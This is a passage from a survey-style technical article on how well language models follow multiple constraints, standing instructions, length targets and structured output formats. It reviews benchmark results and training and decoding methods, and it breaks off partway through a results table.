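The formula assumes that failures are independent and that p stays the same as constraints accumulate. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested both assumptions on 15 models, with one to twelve constraints per prompt and a program to check each one. Failures within an answer were close to independent. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067, where 1 would mean that the two always fail together. When failures did occur together, they mostly had a shared cause, such as a wrong sentence count that broke every constraint depending on it.

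But p fell as constraints were added. The average success rate on individual constraints dropped from 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight, with each added constraint reducing it to about 92% of its previous level. The models met all eight constraints in 5.7% of cases, far more than the 0.41⁸ (less than 0.1%) that the average would imply, because success rates differed widely between models and between constraints. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% full compliance at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

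These thresholds partly reflect how the test was set up. Some constraints are more like puzzles than ordinary requests, and some models used much of their token limit on reasoning, which left less room for the answer. When Vasileva raised Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that failures compounded as constraints were added, without a clear fall in p, the success rate on individual constraints. The study spread one to three IFBench constraints over a conversation and checked the final answer. Across 14 models, full compliance averaged 33.4% for one constraint, 20.5% for two and 12.5% for three, while p stayed between 33% and 40%. The study kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. This removed combinations that are especially hard to satisfy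 together, which may be why p held steady.

Models follow each instruction less reliably when they are given more of them. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time and each of five instructions 82% to 85% of the time. With twenty instructions, the rate for each was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

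Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts and counting only the best, let it handle at most one or two more constraints. The gain from five attempts was only about two fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because a model that fails a prompt tends to fail it again.

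### Hundreds of instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing 10 to 500 given keywords, and tested 20 models on it. The best reasoning models included nearly every keyword when given up to about 150, and a smaller share beyond that. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell steadily as the number of keywords grew, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. At 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them.

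Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran this test a year later, in about May 2026. Its article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize lengthened the list until they failed. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the keywords on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at around 750.

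Including keywords is an unusually easy constraint, however, because a model can work through the list and nothing it writes later can undo a keyword it has included. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested models with between 10 and 160 mixed rules, including word-count ranges, forbidden words, paragraph counts and exact opening text. By 80 rules, none of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, wrote an answer that followed them all. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since even a model that met each of 80 rules 95% of the time would write a perfect answer less than 2% of the time.

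The number of rules also doesn't fully measure load, because some rules apply once and others throughout the answer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Similarly, in *LIFT* (2026), constraints elsewhere in a document had little effect on the best models as long as the number per section stayed the same, though smaller models did get worse.

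### Which instructions models drop first

Compliance weakens most for constraints on the whole answer. In Vasileva's tests, it fell twice as fast for structural constraints, such as sentence counts, as for constraints on particular words. Models met a sentence count every time when it was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across all prompts. For a forbidden word, the figures were 98% and 90%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* also found the largest drops for format and length. A model can avoid a forbidden word one choice at a time, but it has to keep track of the entire answer to meet a sentence count.

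The order of a long list can matter too. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models missed later keywords more often than earlier ones, especially when the list had 150 to 200 of them. At 300 or more, models missed keywords more evenly across the list. Vasileva found that order had almost no effect with at most twelve constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on late ones. Putting the most important rule first is therefore not a safe general strategy.

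### Instructions that must last a whole conversation

Suppose a user begins a conversation with "Always answer in two sentences" and then asks ten questions. The instruction still applies to the tenth answer, even after nine other exchanges.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using constraints taken from real chats. An LLM judge checked each answer against the constraints in force at that turn. Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns when one constraint applied throughout, and by 38% when three did. When the user introduced the three constraints one at a time, it fell by 63%. Part of the 63% fall came from the increase from one constraint to three, but once all three were in force, accuracy was still lower than in conversations that had started with all three.

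Some of the decline may have occurred because the team cut off the oldest part of any conversation that outgrew a model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), and that part could include the instruction. This can't explain the 27% decline in a mixed condition, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

Conversation length alone does not explain the decline. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then fell again. The model could therefore still comply late in a conversation, but became less likely to follow an instruction the further back it was. The model's own answers may add to the problem, because once one of them breaks a constraint, the conversation contains an example of breaking it, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their input.

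This could help explain why Xu and colleagues found no drift in conversations of four to ten turns, where models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the latest one. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the earlier answers in that test, so the conversations did not contain a weaker model's own lapses. The conversations were also much shorter.

Repeating constraints helps models follow them in long conversations. Kutomanov's survey of earlier work describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with conversations of up to 20 turns about images and up to six constraints in force. Averaged over three models, the share of constraints met fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the constraints at the end of the input raised that share by 22.3 points. A product can do this automatically by adding its formatting rules to every message.

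Developers have also started to train models to keep following instructions throughout a conversation, with data such as Rufus-Air's multi-turn conversations and the requirements that the Laguna team adds to system messages. As Kutomanov explains, earlier datasets had at most ten constraints per example, and models tended to fail beyond that number, so RECAST includes examples with many more. Training on them improved compliance with complex instructions. But on AgentIF, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, which come from working agent applications.

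### When the operator and the user disagree

A standing instruction often comes from the operator, the business that builds a product on the model and writes its system message. If the operator writes "Always answer in two sentences" and the user later asks for a full page on why the sky is blue, no answer can satisfy both.

Model developers generally intend the operator's instruction to take priority when it directly conflicts with the user's. The operator may have a good reason for it, such as a small chat window. But the two-sentence rule could also be a default for users who express no preference, in which case the model should write the page the user asked for. The model can't tell from the wording alone which the operator meant. Training on single messages gives it no practice with this problem, because the reward never depends on who set a constraint.

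Xu and colleagues mention two benchmarks from 2025. SysBench tests whether models keep following a system message over several turns, and IHEval tests whether they put system instructions above conflicting user instructions. Most newer work on constraints avoids such conflicts. The simulated user in *ComplexIF* asks only for content so it can't contradict an earlier constraint, and Canaverde and colleagues filtered out incompatible sets of constraints.

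In these tests, models readily switched to the newest constraint when a user replaced an old one. That is the right response, but it suggests that the same habit could lead a model to break an operator's rule that should have stayed in force.

Compliance can also depend on the kind of constraint. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts with constraints that no answer could satisfy together, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". In such conflicts, models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. All 15 models had the same preference. Both constraints came from the user, so this doesn't show how often a model sides with an operator. But it suggests that a model may resolve a conflict by keeping whichever constraint is easier to meet, even though the developer wants it to consider who gave the instruction.

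### The 2025 evidence against reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Several papers from 2025 found that this could reduce compliance with constraints, even though it lets a model count its bullet points and correct a draft before the user sees it.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, introduced MathIF, which adds one to three checkable constraints to 420 mathematics problems. Of 23 reasoning models, the best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the prompts. Training for reasoning, by SFT or reinforcement learning, improved the models' mathematics but lowered compliance, particularly when the chain of thought was long. They attribute this to the extra text that longer reasoning puts between the instruction and the answer. Limiting the reasoning improved compliance but led to more wrong solutions.

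*When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports a similar loss among 15 models and links it to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When models reasoned, they gave less attention to the words stating the constraint. The remedies tested included having the model review its own answer and using reasoning only on prompts where it was likely to help.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as its length, format or language. The best open model tested followed fewer than 25% of these instructions, and compliance was lower on harder problems. The paper tried reasoning over several turns and fine-tuning on synthetic examples as remedies. A model may follow instructions about its answer while ignoring those about its reasoning, so these low scores don't mean that reasoning makes the final answer less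 compliant.

### Does reasoning still reduce compliance?

Comparing a reasoning model with another model can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other training. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Xu and colleagues did the same with newer Qwen models and varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-OSS 120B, whose reasoning can't be turned off. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint.

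| Model | Test | Reasoning off or low | Reasoning on or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | IFEval | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Hunyuan-4B | IFEval | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | ComplexIF | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | ComplexIF | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | ComplexIF | 12.7 | 23.1 |

All five Qwen3 models that Senthil Kumar tested did slightly worse on IFEval with reasoning, while three of four Hunyuan models did better and the fourth stayed the same. The overall changes were small, but between 10% and 24% of prompts switched between passing and failing, in both directions. Reasoning helped with constraints that require counting or coordination across the answer, but hurt with those that one stray word or punctuation mark can break. This grouping came from the Qwen3 results, and the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

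Longer answers account for much of the harm from reasoning, because they give a model more chances to make a small mistake. Reasoning lowered the Qwen3 models' success on exact-form constraints by 8.5 points overall, but by only about 2 points when comparing answers of similar length.

Senthil Kumar also measured how closely the chain of thought addressed each constraint. For counting and coordination constraints, this measure hardly predicted whether the answer complied. Models could discuss a rule at length and then break it, so loss of attention to the instruction is at best a partial explanation.

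On *ComplexIF*, reasoning raised the Qwen3.5 models' scores by 12 to 15 points. ComplexIF's constraints come from IFBench and are harder than IFEval's, so the change from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning may be more useful when a constraint needs planning. Training probably matters too. Rewards for correct mathematics do nothing to preserve compliance, whereas recipes such as Rufus-Air's follow the reasoning training with a round that rewards compliance directly.

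Turning reasoning on improved compliance but lengthened the average Qwen3.5 response on *ComplexIF* from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Even with reasoning on, the 27B model failed more than 60% of the tasks.

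## Why do models miss a requested length, and how is length taught?

A length limit applies to the whole answer, and models break such constraints more often as the number of constraints in a prompt grows. They also miss requested lengths when length is the only constraint. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models simple questions and requested answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only 49.5% of the answers had the right number of words. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 62.7% with its reasoning turned off.

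The wrong answers were usually close, missing by about 1.4 words on average. Six of the models also took a version of the test that accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, and they passed it 89.4% of the time, compared with 47% when they had to hit an exact number.

The wording of a length instruction also affects how often models follow it. When "Answer using exactly N words" became "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the share of correct answers fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. Given the second wording with a target of five, GPT-4o mini wrote the six-word sentence "The capital of France is Paris". People nearly always read the two instructions as meaning the same thing, so some failures come from how a model handles the instruction rather than how it counts.

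### Tokens, words and the missing counter

Take the second bullet point of the French answer to the sky prompt: "Les molécules de l'air dispersent davantage le bleu que le rouge." It has 65 characters, including spaces and the full stop, and 11 or 12 words, depending on whether the word counter splits "l'air". A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might divide it into 17 pieces:

Les / mol / éc / ules / de / l / 'air / dispers / ent / dav / antage / le / bleu / que / le / rouge / .

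The model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how many letters the token has or whether it begins a new word. The model has to learn both during training. Tokenizers also differ, so the same sentence can have 17 tokens for one model and 14 for another.

A second difficulty is that the model can't go back and trim earlier text, as a person can. Once it has written 50 words of a 60-word answer, it can't change those words, so it has to leave room for the ending from the start. It also has no explicit counter, so at every step it must work out again from the text so far how much it has written.

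### How a model keeps a rough count

Models do keep some count of length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" fits because, counting the space before it, the line grows to 46 characters. "Aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new one.

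The researchers traced this decision through the model's activations. The early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Ten patterns of activation represent the total, each responding to a range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Attention then compares the total with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and the model compares that estimate with the length of the next word. When the researchers swapped in the activations for a different position, the model changed where it broke the line.

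The model's count is approximate, and it gets less precise as the line gets longer. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the position in the line from the model's activations, it was typically off by about 5 characters. Line breaking is easier than keeping to 60 words, because the count restarts with each line and the earlier lines show the limit.

Models get worse at counting as texts get longer. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had three small models write summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, then asked each model how long its own summaries were. The errors grew with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts better than token counts and also kept closer to word targets than to token targets. On government reports, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens.

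That is only a correlation, but Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the link in *LARFT* by training models. They first trained four models only to count the words in a text. This hardly changed how well the models kept to a length. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, went from 40.9 to 40.7 on a length benchmark. But when the team then rewarded models for meeting length targets, those that had practised counting scored 3.9 points higher than those that hadn't. Counting practice seems to help a model learn length control, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

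*LARFT* also looked for signs of planning, and found that the activations at the first token of an answer partly predict the answer's total length. A model therefore starts with a rough plan for length, and one purpose of training is to make that plan match the request.

### How far off the answers are

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, measured length over a wide range. They combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and set each length as an exact target, a maximum or a minimum. For exact targets, they calculated the deviation d = (actual length − target) / target and scored the answer as

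100 · e⁵ᵈ, if it is too short
100 · e⁻²ᵈ, if it is too long

An answer 20% too short scores 37, while one 20% too long scores 67. The team penalized long answers less because a user can delete the extra text.

On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, and OpenAI's o3-mini led with 75.4. The models tended to overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones. They underestimated the length of answers that were too long and overestimated the length of answers that were too short. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number of words the user had asked for.

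Maximums were much easier to meet, since any short enough answer satisfies them, and 19 models scored above 90. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave eight models limits of 50 to 200 words, and every model's average answer was under the limit. With a limit of 1,000 words, the averages ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a generous limit is a poor predictor of answer length.

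Newer models more often write too much. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIFEBench to targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 when given a minimum length but only 51.5 when given a maximum, because its answers ran long. It missed exact targets by 66% on average, and GPT-5.4 missed them by 135%. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary users, who specify length in words, not tokens.

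But some of the newest models also exceed word limits. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked models for military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words, based on ten to twelve documents. Claude Fable 5.1 exceeded the limit in 39 of 50 briefs, Claude Opus 5 in 27 of 30 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30. The prompt named twelve steps of analysis to cover, which gave the models plenty to write about, but GPT-6 Astra kept to the limit in all 50 of its briefs with the same prompt.

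### Why very long answers stop early

In *LIFEBench*, no model consistently scored above 40 on targets of 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, an average of over 10% of answers were refusals or attempts to avoid writing the full length, such as ending the text early.

LongWriter, a 2024 project by Bai, Zhang and colleagues, found that models at the time struggled to write more than about 2,000 words, and attributed this to the scarcity of long answers in SFT datasets. If nearly all the examples end within 2,000 words, the model learns to make the token that ends an answer very likely by that point, whatever length the user requested. To address this, the project planned and wrote long texts in parts, then used them as training examples.

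*LIFEBench* supports this explanation. On targets of 8,192 words, the two LongWriter models it tested scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they were built on. But over all exact targets, the Llama version scored 31.9, lower than the ordinary Llama model's 38.1. Long examples evidently taught it to keep writing, but not to stop at the right place. Scarce data may not be the only cause, because base models also produced refusals before any SFT.

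Very long answers also vary in length from one attempt to the next. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times. When they asked GPT-4o mini for a story in 100 sections, about 20,000 words in all, it wrote seven sections and 959 words on average. The LongWriter version of Llama wrote more, but at one target the standard deviation of its answers' lengths was 103% of the average. The team's remedy needs no training and works by suppressing, as the model writes, tokens that tend to lead to known failures, such as ending too soon. This raised the base model's average length by 148% and reduced the variation by 69%.

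Models can write longer outputs than they could in 2024. In the story-writing tests of *Lost in Stories* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, while GPT-5 averaged about 9,050 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 8,930.

### Training for a stated length

SFT on examples with a stated length can make a model worse at following length instructions. *LARFT* collected 8,732 answers of 10 to 4,000 words, stated a length in each prompt and trained four models on them. All four improved on a benchmark of long texts, but their scores fell on LIFEBench, which also includes short targets. One likely reason is that long answers contain most of the tokens, so they influence the training most.

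Preference pairs also give the model examples of answers that are the wrong length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2025), Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues use pairs whose prompts state a limit, and an answer over the limit loses. Suppose raters preferred an 80-word explanation of the blue sky to a 45-word one. If the prompt says "at most 60 words", the 45-word answer wins. If it says "at most 100 words", the 80-word one still wins. Training on both versions teaches the model to follow the number in the prompt rather than to prefer short answers in general.

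A small set of preference pairs may not be enough to teach a model to follow a requested length. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model learned from 426 pairs, including 71 in which the rejected answer was too short and 71 in which it was too long. When the test used different word ranges, the model still often wrote too much after SFT and DPO. This tendency was already strong before training, when the model exceeded those ranges in 744 of 800 answers.

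Verifiers give a more direct reward. In the IF-RLVR experiment on Tülu 3, Pyatkin and colleagues raised success on IFEval's length constraints from 68.6% to 89.3%. Length remained the weakest of the four IFEval categories they report, behind letter case (92.0%), keywords (95.4%) and format (99.2%).

A pass-or-fail check works well for a minimum or maximum, which many answers can meet. But if the target is exactly 60 words and four answers have 48, 57, 75 and 130, all four fail and the model learns nothing. *LARFT* therefore rewards an answer of length L according to its distance from the target c:

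reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

The four answers now earn 0.8, 0.95, 0.75 and 0, so the model learns that 57 words is better than 75. (For a maximum, the reward would have to ignore the distance below the limit, or it would push the model to fill the space.)

The full method adds counting practice during reinforcement learning. After the model writes its answers, the team shows them to it again with the question "Count how many words are in the text above?" and trains it on the correct number. Any answer can be used, including one that missed its target length. The weight of the counting task falls to zero by the end of training.

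| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LIFEBench score | Average deviation | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 31.0% | 80.6 |
| SFT | 30.1 | 60.1% | 77.1 |
| Distance reward | 70.9 | 17.2% | 79.7 |
| Distance reward and counting practice | 80.6 | 10.8% | 81.5 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the distance reward alone lowered the IFEval score from 85.9 to 73.4. With counting practice added, the score fell only to 81.4. The reward also ignores content, so 60 words of padding would get the full reward for a 60-word request. The team discards highly repetitive answers, but that removes only the crudest padding.

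In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck use length rewards to let users set how long a reasoning model's chain of thought should be. Penalising length in general gives users no such control and can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised every token, answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly.

### Planning, drafting and counting with a tool

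*LIFEBench* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted answers in its chain of thought, counted the words and revised. This helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones, where the draft is as long as the answer and the model has to count thousands of words without a tool. On the token version of the benchmark, turning reasoning on raised Claude Opus 4.6's score for exact targets from 35.5 to 53.2.

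*Length Value Model* compares several other methods on the same exact token targets, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Passes | Length score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Prompt that asks for a countdown | 1 | 28.8 | 141% |
| Eight answers, keeping the closest | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
| Steering by predicted length | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Token count supplied between segments | 8 | 66.6 | 16% |
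| Repeated revision | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| Revision with steering | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

The paper's own method, steering, uses a second model that learns to predict how many tokens remain until the end of the answer. At each step, the system considers several likely next tokens and picks the one whose predicted remaining length best fits the target. The language model itself doesn't change, but generating an answer takes about 1.9 times as long, even in the faster version.

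A program can also supply the count while the model writes. Xiao and colleagues interrupt the model after each sentence and insert the number of words so far. On government reports, this raised the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within 10 words of the target from 6% to 48%, with almost no loss of quality. On general questions, the model sometimes prioritized the word count over the answer, and its quality score for word targets fell from 8.06 to 7.50. Fine-tuning on examples that included the counts brought quality back to 8.07 and cut the average error to 14 words, compared with 46 for the original model.

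The simplest way to enforce a length limit is to stop the model when it reaches the limit, but this can cut off a sentence or the answer itself. In *Length Value Model*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved about 6% of school mathematics problems when a hard limit held its solutions to roughly 200 tokens on average. When the model was instead steered towards shorter solutions, with the same average length, it solved about 63%.

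The method needed depends on the target length and how exact it must be. For a maximum of up to a few hundred words, a plain instruction usually works, and a program can check the result and ask for a revision if it is too long. For very short answers where a few words more or less don't matter, giving the model a range avoids most failures. For an exact length of a few hundred words, a counter or a model trained with a distance reward is more reliable than an instruction. Xiao's tests stopped at 400 words, so they don't show whether a counter alone would work for a text of several thousand. For a text that long, it is probably better to plan in sections, as LongWriter did to make its examples, and have a program count the words in each section as the model finishes it.

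## How is a requested format taught, and does it cost accuracy?

Developers use the examples, preference pairs and verifiers described earlier to teach formats that people read, such as word limits and bulleted lists. Readers can overlook small faults in these formats, so an answer three words over its limit is usually still usable, as is a list with four bullet points instead of three.

When a program reads the answer, one wrong character can make the whole answer unusable. Most such programs take JSON, a notation that puts named fields and their values inside braces. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields the program needs and whether each value is text, a number or a list.

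Suppose a physics website asks a model for the wavelength of blue light in nanometres, and the schema allows a single field, "nm", containing a whole number. The answer `{"nm": 450}` works, but `{"nm": "450 nm"}` fails because the quotation marks turn the value into text. The correct object also fails if the model writes "Here is your JSON:" in front of it, even though a person would understand both of the failed answers.

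Developers can train a model to write valid output more often, or they can use constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing anything else.

### Rewarding valid JSON

A schema check can serve as the verifier in RLVR. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach because SFT was difficult without good example answers for the collected schemas. The paper's validator gives a detailed score instead of a pass or fail.

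The designer of the reward also has to decide how much the values themselves should count. *RL-Struct* (2025) gives a weight of 1.0 each to valid syntax and the right structure, but only 0.5 to correct content, so that the model learns the syntax first. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models that also read images, puts the values first:

reward = α · (share of fields with the right value), with α = 1 if the object fits the schema and 0.8 if it does not

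Under this rule, an object with every value right and one forbidden extra field earns 0.8. An object that fits the schema but has half its values wrong earns 0.5. The team also tried SFT on the same 14,000 examples. The team suspects that a 3-billion-parameter model learns less from its own attempts than from the answers of stronger models.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding doesn't change the model's parameters. A program turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. Before each token, it works out which tokens the grammar permits and masks the others, which means setting their probability to zero. For the wavelength, the steps could run as follows:

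| Text so far | Permitted next | Examples of masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `{"` | "Here", "Sure" |
| `{"` | `nm` | any other field name |
| `{"nm` | `":` | any letter |
| `{"nm": ` | a digit or a minus sign | a quotation mark |
| `{"nm": 450` | another digit or `}` | a comma, "nm" |
| `{"nm": 450}` | the token that ends the answer | any further text |

The permitted tokens then share all the probability. If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the new probability is

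p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the grammar permits t, and 0 if it does not

where Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose that after `{"nm": ` the model gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.6, "450" a probability of 0.3 and "700" a probability of 0.1. Masking the quotation mark leaves Z = 0.4, so "450" rises to 0.75 and "700" to 0.25. The type error is now impossible. But 700 nanometres is the wavelength of red light, and the mask has no effect on the odds between the right number and the wrong one.

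### From Structured Outputs to current tools

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a product that combined training with constrained decoding. OpenAI's earlier "JSON mode" made valid JSON more likely but didn't guarantee that it would fit a given schema. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored under 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to handle complicated schemas, scored 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

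The guarantee had exceptions, since the model could still refuse an unsafe request or reach its token limit before finishing an object. The product also supported only part of the schema language.

That last restriction mattered in practice. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six constrained decoding tools. The table shows the share of schemas for which some of these tools produced valid output. OpenAI's tool ran on the company's own model and the others ran on Llama 3.2 1B, so its column isn't directly comparable with theirs.

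| Schemas from GitHub | No constraint | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65% | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| Medium | 38% | 69% | 52% | 12% |
| Hard | 13% | 41% | 28% | 9% |

OpenAI's tool scored low because it rejected most of the schemas. When it accepted one, the output was valid at least 92% of the time. XGrammar accepted far more schemas, but its grammars sometimes allowed invalid output.

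Masking can even save time. Where the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the rest of a field name, Guidance can insert the text without running the model. On one set of schemas this cut the time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

On simpler schemas, current constrained decoding tools prevent invalid output even from very small models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 79% and 100% of each model's answers were valid. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all answers were valid.

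Without constrained decoding, models are much better at common formats than at rare ones. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 18 formats. Most scored above 90% when writing JSON, HTML or CSV, but all struggled with TOML, used for configuration files, and Mermaid, used for diagrams. GPT-4o had the best overall average, 76.0%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

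### The 2024 dispute over accuracy

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that required formats made models worse at reasoning. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt set a JSON schema. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so broken syntax can't explain the difference.

Some of the accuracy losses come from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because the model had fewer possible answers to confuse.

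Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* in November 2024 on behalf of .txt, a company that builds constrained-decoding tools. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts weren't equivalent. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, giving a schema or mentioning JSON. Tam's team had also used a second language model to find the answers in the text, which recovered many badly formatted answers. In one set of free-text results, a strict pattern search found the right answer in 35% of cases and the second model in 57%.

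Kurt then ran the last-letter task on Llama 3 8B with a clearer JSON prompt. Accuracy was 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) accepts the criticism of Tam's methods, though it still argues that structured output can do harm.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Tam and colleagues compared free text with JSON. Kurt used a JSON prompt both times and changed only the decoder, so that comparison couldn't show whether asking for JSON had already lowered the score.

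### Is it the request or the decoder?

Newer work separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. The formatted answers were usually shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens, which suggests that the models wrote out less of their reasoning in the answer.

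Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to training or scale, because the developers don't publish those details.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open models. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

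Yet Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the decoder can't lower accuracy if the correct answer fits the grammar and if the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without masking. Their proof uses Z from the formula above. At each step, masking divides the probability of the correct answer by that step's Z. Z is never greater than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same, as it did when "450" went from 0.3 to 0.75.

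It also marks a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" for 89000. The grammar blocks the comma, and the model may then add an extra zero and write 890000, which is wrong, whereas a person would have accepted "89,000".

In experiments on open models, Nguyen's team found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same. On the last-letter task, constrained decoding raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. Part of that gain came from extra information in the grammar, which required an answer of exactly four letters.

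The 25-point loss on Llama 3.1 8B is therefore hard to explain as a general effect of masking. When Geng's team tested the instruction-tuned version of that model on school mathematics, every decoding tool raised its score, from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. The schema, the prompt or the grammar probably accounts for much of the difference.

Enforcing a format can reduce accuracy for particular combinations of model and grammar. In Lee's tests, GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on mathematics with an enforced JSON format but lost 59 points with an enforced XML format, where it began to fill the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

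### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses to a requested format depends on how close the task is to the limit of what the model can do. Fan tested four models on hard competition mathematics under three conditions: free text, JSON from the start, and free reasoning followed by JSON.

| Model | Free text | JSON from the start | Reasoning, then JSON |
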